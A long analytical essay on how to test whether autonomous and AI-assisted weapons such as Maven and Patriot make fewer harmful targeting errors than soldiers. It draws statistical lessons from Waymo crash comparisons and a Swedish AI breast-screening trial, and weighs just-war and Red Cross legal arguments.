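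A newer accuracy figure for a different product also leaves out misidentification. Ryan Tseng, president of the American company Shield AI, said in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* that munitions using the company's software hit their targets at least 75 percent of the time in real conflicts. That may be a large improvement where jamming throws other weapons off course. But the figure counts a munition as a success if it hits the house it was aimed at, even if someone chose the wrong house, and it doesn't show where the misses landed.

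Accuracy also has to improve as the pace of attacks increases, or the number of errors will grow. According to GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. If the military attacked all of them and 1 percent were wrong, the number of wrong attacks would rise from 10 to 50 a day. To keep it at 10, the error rate would have to fall to 0.2 percent. Manson thinks the faster pace is eroding people's ability to check, which would raise the error rate.

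### What a clean record proves

A manufacturer might report that its weapon made no harmful errors in a test. How reassuring this is depends on the number of trials. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting through one trial without an error is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n independent trials is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

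(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 100 error-free trials, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes about 300 error-free trials, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. A single error requires a new calculation, which gives a higher upper limit on the error rate.

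The Army was confident in the Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War, when the system engaged about 42 Scuds and fired on no allied aircraft. By the rule, a clean record over 42 engagements is compatible with a fratricide rate of up to 7 percent. If all 11 engagements of 2003 had been against enemy missiles, the upper limit calculated from them would still have been about 24 percent (using the exact formula, since 3 ÷ n is too rough for so few trials).

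### How many engagements a comparison needs

Showing that a machine makes fewer errors than people takes much more data than showing that its error rate is low, because luck affects both sides. Suppose that people make harmful errors in 2 percent of engagements and a machine in 1 percent, and that each arm of the trial has n engagements. The observed gap will vary by chance around the true gap of 1 percentage point. The usual measure of that variation, the *standard error*, is

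√[(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ n] = √(0.0295 ÷ n)

Researchers conventionally accept a gap as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, since chance alone produces a gap that large only 5 percent of the time. They also want a good chance of detecting a real improvement. For an 80 percent chance, known as 80 percent *power*, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total:

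0.01 = 2.8 × √(0.0295 ÷ n)

n = 2.8² × 0.0295 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300

So the trial needs about 2,300 engagements in each arm. People would make about 46 harmful errors in their arm, and the machine would make about 23 in its arm. At 11 engagements per campaign, Patriot batteries would need about 210 campaigns like the one in 2003 to fill one arm.

The same formula gives very different answers for other error rates.

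| People's error rate | Machine's error rate | Engagements needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 520 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |

If a machine cut errors tenfold, a trial could show it fairly quickly. Showing that a machine halves an error rate that is already low takes an enormous trial. Makers of driverless cars face the same problem, though they measure miles driven instead of engagements. Sceptics need as much data to support their claim as supporters do. A trial of 100 engagements per arm that finds no significant difference does not show that the machine is no better than people.

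Software that helps choose targets can be used often enough to reach these sample sizes. The United States made 13,500 strikes in the 2026 war with Iran, nearly six times the number needed in each group to detect a fall in the error rate from 2 to 1 percent, but hardly any of them could have gone in the group without Maven. Large samples are harder to get for air defence, because crews may fire only a few times in a war.

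### Different ground, different weather

All of these calculations assume that the trials resemble the engagements the machine will face. That assumption can fail badly. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven models had a success rate of 70 percent in Afghanistan but only 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

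An average score hides this weakness if the test includes little difficult terrain. At the success rates from Afghanistan and the Philippines, a test with 90 percent dusty ground and 10 percent jungle would give an overall score of 66 percent. The same software would score 34 percent in a war with the opposite mix. Testers should therefore publish a separate score for each kind of terrain and weather, each based on enough trials.

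A change of camera angle can be enough to make a targeting program unreliable. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force program in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile seen at a slant. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time but still reported 90 percent confidence. Requiring 90 percent confidence before the program could act would therefore have prevented few of its mistakes.

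People also do worse in unfamiliar or difficult conditions. The soldiers in Kogler's study shot at most of the friendly targets when they wore the darkest goggles. A drop in a machine's score in such conditions therefore doesn't by itself show that people would do better, and testers need to test both in the same conditions. The Pentagon figures published by Bloomberg include a bad-weather score for Maven, but Air Force Times gives no bad-weather score for the analysts.

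Testers can prepare for conditions they know about, for example by filming in snow if they know it causes errors. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research whom Brookings quotes, argues that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited samples developers use to build and verify a system. Some of that variation will be of kinds nobody thought to include, and more trials under familiar conditions won't reveal it.

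### Enemies who deceive

An enemy deliberately looks for a weapon's weak points. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because troops camouflage them. He expects it to work better in a large offensive, when vehicles are in the open. A test against uncamouflaged vehicles could therefore produce an accuracy figure that holds for the first days of a war but is misleading a few months later.

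Camouflage mostly causes missed targets, which are not harmful errors. It can still lead to harm if operators respond by accepting less certain detections, as Lavender's users reportedly did when they ran short of names. Deception can also direct a weapon at the wrong people, for example if a fighter who suspects that software is tracking his phone leaves it in someone else's house.

Camouflage and decoys fool people too, but soldiers who learn of a new trick can warn each other the same day. To update an automated system, developers may need new images and a new version of the software. Training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images.

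### New versions and identical copies

Strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the version of the program that was tested. If a developer releases an update every month and the army runs 300 trials of each version without an error, it will have 3,600 error-free trials after a year. If all 3,600 counted, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 0.08 percent on the error rate. But only the last 300 count fully for the version now in service, and they give an upper limit of 1 percent. The earlier trials help only to the extent that the updates left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

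An update can be as large as replacing Maven's language model. CSIS reports that Anthropic's model Claude has supplied Maven's language functions. It also reports that in 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use of Anthropic's models, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them within six months. Palantir says its software can work with many companies' models. That makes a replacement easier to install, but the new model will make different mistakes, and tests done with Claude won't reveal them.

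When developers choose the best scorers from many algorithms, the winning scores can overstate true accuracy. In 2021 and 2022 the Maven team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. If 1,500 algorithms all had a true accuracy of 60 percent and were each tested on 100 images, the best would score about 75 percent by luck alone. Developers can avoid this error by retesting the selected algorithms on images not used in the selection.

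The number of independent trials may also be much smaller than the number of engagements. Two soldiers on different hills will sometimes make different mistakes about the same curved piece of metal. Two copies of a program with the same sensors and settings will make the same mistake, as the Patriot batteries near Karbala did. Statisticians allow for such similarity with a correction:

effective number of trials = n ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × s]

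Here k is the number of engagements in each group with shared conditions, and s is how similar their outcomes are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 2,300 engagements come in groups of 10 and s is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 1,200 independent ones. If s is 1, they provide only as much as 230. An army could therefore fly 10,000 drones over the same town in the same week and learn little about how they would behave elsewhere.

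Identical copies also have an advantage, since engineers can correct a fault in all of them once they discover it. By then, though, many copies may have acted on the fault.

### Simulation

A simulation can test situations that would be too rare, expensive or dangerous to reproduce with real weapons. Programmers can simulate 100,000 airliners flying past an air-defence battery, switch off their transponders at random, and count how often the software would fire, then repeat the exercise with one setting changed. The prewar Patriot simulations of a 60-second delay made this kind of comparison, which no army could have run with real aircraft.

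The large numbers are misleading, though. After 100,000 trials without an error, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.003 percent, but that limit applies only to errors in the simulation. The programmers decide how its civilians behave. If none of them cut grass with sickles near a military post, the software can never make the mistake that killed a girl in Kunar during these tests. The simulated enemy likewise uses only the tricks that the programmers gave it.

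Artificial images raise the same difficulty. Pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce, so developers increasingly generate some from real data to train their software. If they also test the software on generated images, they may be measuring how well it recognises those images rather than real missiles. Simulation is therefore better at finding faults than at proving that few remain. A single simulated shootdown of an airliner reveals a fault if the same thing could happen to a real airliner.

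### Replay of recorded data

In a replay, the software processes recordings from real operations, such as the video from a past drone strike. The Maven team's test with the shepherd was a small replay. Real recordings include the haze, clutter and odd behaviour that programmers leave out of simulations. Engineers can also run every new version on the same recordings.

Replay also reduces the number of cases needed to compare the machine with people, because both can judge the same recordings. If people make errors in 2 percent of cases and the machine in 1 percent, and their errors are unrelated, about 2,300 recordings are enough, half the total needed if people and the machine judged separate sets. If the machine fails only on cases that people also get wrong, about 780 are enough. The analysts should not have seen the recordings before or know how the events ended.

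The choice of recordings matters in the shepherd example because the team already knew that an analyst had been slow in that case. A fair test would also include videos in which the analyst was quick, and videos with no shepherd, to see how often the software reported one by mistake. The software has to avoid false detections as well as find real people quickly, and Maven was still producing ten false detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine.

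Many recordings no longer exist. When Maven's developers tried to build software to find submarines, they found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol planes were wiped after each mission. Where recordings survive, testers still need to know who was actually there. The drone over Basim Razzo's house in Mosul filmed no women or children outdoors, so software that interpreted every frame correctly might also have concluded that no family lived there. The video could serve as a test case only because Razzo survived and people investigated.

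A recording also can't change in response to what the machine does. Arkin's robot might drive closer for a second look, but a replay contains only the views the original crew chose. If the machine would have acted after ten seconds, the rest of the video shows what happened because the crew waited.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the machine works on live data during real operations and records what it would have done, but it can't fire, and the crew makes its decisions without seeing the machine's advice. Afterwards, investigators compare the machine's choices with the crew's and with what they can learn about the people and vehicles involved. The trial tests the software version the army plans to use, in current weather and against current enemy tactics, and nobody dies because of the machine's mistakes. The trial can continue until it has collected 2,300 cases.

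The crew's decisions limit what investigators can learn. Suppose that the machine would have attacked 50 vehicles, and that the crew attacked 30 of them and let 20 go. Investigators may find out who was in the 30. The other 20 drove away, and they matter most because they could have carried fighters whom the crew missed or families whom the machine would have killed. If investigators score only the 30, they will leave out every wrongful attack that the crew's judgment prevented. They could pick some of the 20 at random and have a drone follow them, or send someone to ask who was inside. The trial will be misleading without this check, although it takes surveillance time that commanders will want for other things.

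A silent trial also doesn't show how the machine's advice affects the crew, which the army would have to measure in an exercise. It doesn't show how the enemy would react either, because fighters who have never faced the weapon have no reason to learn what deceives it. The army would therefore need to keep checking random samples of the weapon's decisions after it begins to fire.

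## How driving and medicine compare machines with people

No army has published a comparison of human and machine error rates that meets the requirements described so far. Civilian researchers have come much closer in two fields where mistakes can also kill. Car companies and insurers have compared driverless cars with human drivers, and Swedish doctors have tested software that helps radiologists find breast cancer.

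### Eleven crashes in 2015

The first attempt to compare self-driving cars with human drivers met most of the problems that armies face in comparing automated weapons with people. Schoettle and Sivak (2015), in *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*, compared test cars from Google, Delphi and Audi with all ordinary vehicles in the United States. The self-driving cars had 11 crashes in about 1.2 million miles, or 9.1 per million miles. Ordinary vehicles had 1.9 per million miles, so the self-driving cars appeared almost five times as likely to crash. But the self-driving cars were not at fault in any of the 11 crashes, and in eight they were stopped or moving at no more than 5 miles per hour.

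Part of the gap arose because California required companies to report even trivial crashes, while the national figure included only crashes reported to the police. When Schoettle and Sivak added an estimate of the unreported crashes, the human rate rose to 4.1. The 95 percent confidence intervals were 4.5 to 16.3 for the self-driving cars and 3.5 to 4.7 for ordinary vehicles. Because these overlapped, the researchers could not rule out that the self-driving cars were safer.

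The two rates also used different units. The human figure counted crashes, while the self-driving figure counted self-driving cars that had crashed. A collision between two ordinary cars is one crash but two crashed cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, warns against this mismatch in the notes to its safety data and gives an average of 1.8 vehicles per crash. Multiplying 4.1 by 1.8 gives a human rate of about 7.4 crashed cars per million miles. The self-driving cars' rate of 9.1 is only about a quarter higher. With only 11 crashes, chance could easily produce a gap that size.

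Other differences favoured the self-driving cars. They avoided snow, and people drove Google's cars for about 43 percent of their total distance. If the drivers took over on the harder stretches, the software's record looked better than it should have.

### How many miles would be enough

A year later, Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at RAND, estimated in *Driving to safety* how far a company would have to drive its cars on the road for a reliable comparison with human drivers. They concluded that proving reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety, according to Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self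 driving cars*.

The numbers are so large because deaths are rare. American roads have about one death per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher than that. Showing an improvement takes far longer. Suppose that driverless cars really have 20 percent fewer deaths, or 0.8 per 100 million miles. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, the gap of 0.2 must again be 2.8 standard errors wide. With n in hundreds of millions of miles, and treating the human rate as known exactly,

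0.2 = 2.8 × √(0.8 ÷ n)

n = 2.8² × 0.8 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 157

That is about 16 billion miles, during which the driverless cars would be involved in about 125 deaths.

One objection is that engineers already know something about a car before it goes on the road. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher describes work with colleagues that adds evidence from road miles to the confidence engineers already have from design and testing. This is more realistic and requires fewer miles, but he adds that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. For a weapon, that initial confidence would come largely from simulations and replays, which have the weaknesses already described.

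### Waymo's record

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes with a *benchmark*, its estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles, excluding freeways | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
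| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars had about 180. That gap is too large to be due to chance. Waymo also counts every crash its cars were in, regardless of fault, so the result doesn't depend on judgments about blame.

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically reliable one. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three over the same distance. Kalra and Paddock's warning therefore still applies to deaths ten years later, although Waymo has driven far enough to compare injuries. Armies would face the same difficulty with their rarest and worst errors, such as the strike on the school in Minab. They could measure the rate of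 ordinary mistakes long before they knew how often the software contributed to a disaster.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers published their method in peer-reviewed papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways.

They then adjust for where in each county the cars drive, since dense districts have more crashes. Suppose, with invented figures, that people have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and that they do 20 percent of their driving in the centre. Their overall rate is 2.8. A robotaxi company that does 70 percent of its driving in the centre, with 3 crashes per million miles, would look slightly worse than people. Reweighting the human rates to match the company's driving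 gives

0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8

and the robotaxis now have over a third fewer crashes than people would have on the same streets. This is a *matched benchmark*. The same calculation would correct the earlier example in which a machine looked safer than soldiers only because it did most of its fighting in open desert.

The last step corrects for unreported crashes. Federal researchers estimate that the police don't hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, so dividing the reported rate by 0.68 gives an estimate of the true rate. This correction raises the human crash rate, but Waymo's advantage remains without it. The benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's 0.67 would still be about 74 percent lower. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and gives the same 82 percent as the injury comparison.

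Some differences between the Waymo and human data remain. Human mileage data don't include the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. The cities in the comparison have little snow, so the results don't apply to winter driving in Chicago. Waymo also uses a national estimate of crash underreporting, but the rate varies from place to place.

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers as well, but nobody records how many miles they drive. It has compared them with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and still had 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newer cars.

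### An outside check

Waymo's analysis of its own product needs checking, and outsiders could check it because the company publishes its mileage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did so in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that car insurers fund. Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for such studies, but the new study used a different method from Waymo's.

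The researchers reduced the machines' crash figures to those that people would have reported, rather than increasing the human figures to allow for unreported crashes. Federal rules require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and the researchers read the accounts filed from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates and irrelevant incidents, they had 736 crashes. They kept the 159 for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. In 64 of these, a Waymo car had been driving itself with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles this way.

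That gave a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent). Injury crashes were 81 percent less common, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 percent.

The two analyses agree less about individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the rate of 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues give. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. The IIHS figure has neither adjustment and covers a wider region that includes Oakland. Both analyses found that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but if the difference had been smaller, the choice of baseline could have reversed the result. For crashes of all kinds, IIHS found only a 35 percent reduction there. Streetsblog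 USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests this may reflect inconsistent police reporting.

The study also found an advantage unrelated to better driving. Of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed, 31 were empty. No one was injured in 81 percent of those 31 crashes, compared with 55 percent of the crashes in which the Waymo car was occupied. An empty robotaxi has fewer people to hurt, just as an uncrewed weapon has no soldier on board. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its advantage in airbag deployments is just as large. This is a good answer, but the empty seats probably still account for part of the fall in injuries.

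Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises a different objection in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). He says Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so a total covering many years may not describe the cars now on the road. Waymo answers that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the data by version would leave too little for reliable statistics. Reimer also points out that remote staff can help a car in difficulty. Waymo's record therefore reflects how the software performs with human help available.

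### The freeway ban

Incidents in November 2026 showed the limits of Waymo's figures. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways from 11 November. The regulator said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective measures. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had also done so after similar incidents in May, and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

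None of this contradicts the 82 percent figure, because that figure excludes freeways. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California only in November 2025 and has too few freeway miles for a comparison. The construction-zone incidents also caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have counted as crashes. An army that counted only harmful errors could likewise miss a dangerous pattern until it killed someone. It should also record near misses, such as when the Gettysburg's second missile narrowly missed a pilot's aircraft in the Red Sea.

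The three cars also failed together, as the Patriot batteries near Karbala did. The regulator let the cars stay on city streets, where the evidence in their favour was strong. An army could similarly approve a weapon only for conditions in which it had been compared with people.

### A randomised trial in Sweden

Even a well-matched benchmark can miss a difference that nobody thought to measure. Medical researchers deal with this by assigning people to groups at random. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI, so the two groups were likely to be similar in age, health and everything else that might affect the result. Neither the Afghan drone study nor the Somali figures were based on random assignment.

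In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software rated how likely each image was to show cancer and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those rated most likely to show cancer.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 338 of the 420 cancers in its group, or 80.5 percent, while ordinary screening detected 262 of 355, or 73.8 percent. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. Doctors diagnosed the remaining cancers, known as *interval cancers*, between screenings. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the ordinary group. After adjusting for the slightly different sizes of the groups, the AI group had 12 percent fewer, a difference that could be due to chance.

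The two groups should have had nearly the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of these would probably have been found years later without AI, and finding them early may have helped the women. Others might never have made anyone ill, and finding those raises the detection rate without benefiting the patient. Interval cancers are the stricter measure, because many of them are cancers that the screening missed.

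### What a non-inferiority test can prove

The researchers did not need to show that the software reduced interval cancers. An earlier analysis of the trial had found that it cut the number of readings by radiologists by 44 percent, so it would be worth having even if it were only about as safe as ordinary screening. They therefore used a *non-inferiority test*, which asks whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a small amount. Researchers fix that amount, the *margin*, before they see the results. The new method passes if

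upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for (new error rate ÷ old error rate) < 1 + margin

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The software passed narrowly, because the 20 percent margin required the upper end of the interval to be below 1.20. The trial gives good evidence that screening with AI does not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than a fifth, but it does not prove that the rate falls.

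This is a stronger result than finding no significant difference. A trial of 50 women in each group would almost certainly have found no significant difference in interval cancers, however bad the software was. But it would have failed a non-inferiority test because its confidence interval would have been far too wide.

Armies could use such a test where a machine's main benefit is something other than fewer errors, such as keeping soldiers out of danger. It would take a lot of data. If the machine and people are in fact equally good and errors are rare, an 80 percent chance of passing requires about

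errors needed in each arm = 2 × [2.8 ÷ ln(1 + margin)]²

With a margin of 20 percent, the trial must record about 470 harmful errors in each arm. If the weapon and the soldiers both make such errors in 2 percent of engagements, each arm needs about 24,000 engagements. A margin of 50 percent would reduce that to about 4,800, but the army could then approve a weapon that harmed up to 50 percent more people than soldiers would.

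Small margins can also add up. Suppose an army tests each new version of its software against the previous one and allows an error rate up to 20 percent higher. If each version is slightly less than 20 percent worse than the last, every version could pass, yet after four of them the error rate would have roughly doubled. Testers should therefore keep comparing new versions with the original human baseline.

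In the Swedish trial, radiologists read the images in both groups and decided which women to call back. One group's radiologists used the software and the other's worked without it. A test of automated weapons needs both of those groups and a third in which the machine works alone. The trial supports giving experts a good aid and letting them spend less time on easy cases. Because it never tested the software alone, a manufacturer could not soundly cite it as a reason to take soldiers out of targeting decisions.

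### What armies could copy

Armies could start by recording every engagement, including any software recommendation and what the crew did with it, so that errors can be expressed as a rate. Mileage serves the same purpose in driving research. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate for Waymo because the company publishes its mileage. It gives no rate for Waymo's rival Cruise, which had 50 crashes that met the researchers' standard but did not release comparable mileage.

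With those records, analysts could also build a matched baseline. They would calculate how often people make harmful errors in each combination of terrain, target type and rules, then weight those rates by the share of the machine's engagements that fall in each combination. An army would need good records of human errors in the same categories, so it would have to start collecting them before the machine replaced people.

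Giving outsiders access to the records is technically simple but politically harder. Waymo publishes a list of its crashes with the reference numbers of the federal reports, so researchers can repeat its calculations or try a different method. An army couldn't publish the position of every battery during a war, but it could give complete records to an inspector general or to analysts with security clearance, and let them publish the error rates.

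Records need to be complete and clear as well as accessible. Companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the crash accounts that Teoh and colleagues read, and phrases such as "minor damage" were vague. The researchers want standard codes in place of free text, and a legal duty to report mileage. They warn that reading every account by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. An army would face the same problem if its software multiplied the number of strikes.

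### What is harder to copy

Random assignment is fairly easy in exercises. In war, commanders will want to send new software where the need is greatest, and may refuse to withhold it from troops in danger. The ethics also differ from those of a medical trial, because patients can decline to join and doctors can stop the trial if one group does badly, while a family living near a target has no choice about being in the group with the worse machine.

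Roads and clinics are also more stable than wars. Streets change slowly enough that Waymo could collect 271 million miles of fairly comparable driving, while Maven moved between Somalia, Afghanistan and Ukraine within a few years. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, so it can measure a new error rate much faster than a Patriot unit could.

Driving and medicine don't involve an enemy. Most drivers are trying to avoid a collision, and tumours don't adapt to the software that detects them. But enemy soldiers will try to deceive an automated weapon, so its early error rate may not last.

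Armies also often lack a reliable way to check whether the machine was right. A biopsy can show whether a woman has cancer, and a crash leaves damaged cars and usually a witness. After an air strike, the attacker and a dead man's relatives may still disagree years later about whether he was a fighter. Unless someone can settle that question, even a randomised trial with perfect records of every engagement could not produce an error rate.

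## Whether beating the human error rate is enough

Suppose an army ran a fair trial and found that its autonomous weapon made half as many harmful errors as soldiers using the best procedures. Arkin would say the army may have a moral duty to use it. Others would allow its use only under further conditions, and some would still prohibit it.

### Lower risk for the people who bear it

The philosophers Simpson and Müller (2016) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that such weapons could be permissible, but unlike Arkin, they don't base this on fewer total deaths. They think a state that exposes someone to a risk must be able to justify it to that person, and that benefits to other people are not enough.

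In an example from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 people die. Another almost removes the risk for 19 million people but makes it five times as high for the remaining million, and 11 people die. The second policy saves more lives, but the million people whose risk rises could fairly object to it.

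An autonomous weapon also redistributes risk, because it takes one side's soldiers out of danger and leaves the other side's civilians exposed to its mistakes. Simpson and Müller reply that human soldiers already put those civilians at risk. If a river regularly floods a valley, a dam upstream adds a new danger, but the villagers still gain if the dam is less likely to drown them than the river was. They therefore require the risk to non-combatants to be lower than the risk from an all-human army and as low as technology allows. A weapon that halved the human error rate would fail the second condition if engineers could have built one that cut it by three quarters.

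In their view, a weapon that met both conditions might still be wrong to use for other reasons. They want governments to license such weapons only after thorough testing and inspection. They call whether machines will pose less risk than soldiers "a deep and difficult question".

A lower average error rate may not satisfy Simpson and Müller's principle. For example, soldiers' mistakes might give everyone in a city of 100,000 people a 10 in 100,000 risk of death, so 10 people would die. A machine might lower the risk to 2 in 100,000 for most residents but often confuse farmers' pickup trucks with armed ones, giving the 10,000 people who travel in such trucks a risk of 50 in 100,000. About 7 people would die instead of 10, but the truck users would be five times as likely to be killed as before. Simpson and Müller state their first condition for non-combatants as a group, but the truck users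 have the same complaint as the million people in Lenman's example. Testers would need to measure error rates for different groups of civilians to find out whether a weapon increases the risk to some of them.

### From fewer errors to a legal duty

Lewis goes further in the CNA paper, arguing that if states can show that autonomous weapons reduce the risk to civilians, using them may count as a feasible precaution, and the law might even require it in some circumstances. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges attackers to take "all feasible precautions" in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians.

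This reading is reasonable, because a commander who decides against an available, safer weapon should have a good reason. But commanders owe this duty in each attack, while an error rate is an average over many attacks.

| Invented rates of harmful error | Open road (80% of attacks) | Market (20% of attacks) | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3% | 4% | 3.2% |
| Machine | 0.5% | 6% | 1.6% |

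The machine's overall error rate is half that of people, but in the market it makes 50 percent more errors than they do. A commander who used it there because of its lower average error rate would be choosing the more dangerous option.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, explains that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances of the time, including military ones. A commander who has no autonomous weapon therefore doesn't violate the article by sending soldiers. The ICRC says the article may also require a commander to use another weapon instead of an autonomous one if the other weapon would let a person intervene before the strike or let the attacker warn civilians.

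The clause of Article 57 that Lewis cites covers incidental harm, which mostly means harm to civilians near a target. Misidentification fits better under a separate duty in the same article, to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Software can help verify targets without firing a weapon. If a program can tell a sickle from a rifle better than soldiers can, an army has a strong reason under Article 57 to let soldiers consult it. The army has a reason under the article to remove the soldiers only if they make more errors with the program's help than the program makes alone. That can happen, as Vaccaro and colleagues found in other tasks.

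### The Red Cross position

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and any whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. The rest could be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only in places without civilians. The proposal doesn't cover software such as Maven, which advises a person. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

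The ICRC argues that a person's legal status can change within seconds. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected from attack. To a sensor, a man laying down his rifle and raising his hands may look much like a man about to fire it. A civilian who steals weapons from a base remains protected if he wants them for himself, but not while he is helping the enemy. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon can't make such judgments, because he doesn't know whom it will strike or when. The ICRC therefore finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using one against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

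Much of this is a prediction about performance, so a trial could prove it wrong. Testers could have soldiers surrender in many ways and compare how often people and machines recognise it. If the machines did better, most of the legal objection would lose its force. The thief's motive is a weaker example, because a sentry can't see it either.

The ethical objection would remain even if autonomous weapons made fewer errors than people. ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) raises concerns about the loss of human agency, human dignity and clear moral responsibility, which together might rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people. If an enemy soldier is owed a human judgment about whether he may be killed, using a machine with a lower error rate does not meet that obligation.

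Trabucco and Heller reply that if machines ever complied with the law better than soldiers, a ban would be a decision "to prefer more death to less death" because humans were doing the killing. The ethical objection could then mean accepting more deaths, but that doesn't refute it. States already prohibit some weapons without comparing the number of deaths. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, even though blinding a soldier is less deadly than shooting one. Still, anyone who would keep a ban on automated weapons even if they complied better than soldiers should say how many extra civilian deaths would be too many.

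Simpson and Müller accept that some people might prefer a higher risk of dying at human hands to a lower risk from a robot. They expect this aversion to fade as robots become ordinary, as early reluctance to use self-service tills did. They also point out that killing with artillery no longer seems more disrespectful than killing in close combat. Artillery is the better comparison, since gunners often can't see the people they hit. But people on the gunner's side choose when and where each shell lands, and the ICRC wants people to keep that kind of choice.

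Aversion to autonomous weapons is common for now. Trabucco and Heller cite polling across 26 countries in which more than 60 percent of people opposed them. Pollsters could more usefully ask people who live near the fighting whether they would accept twice the risk of a mistaken attack to have a person decide.

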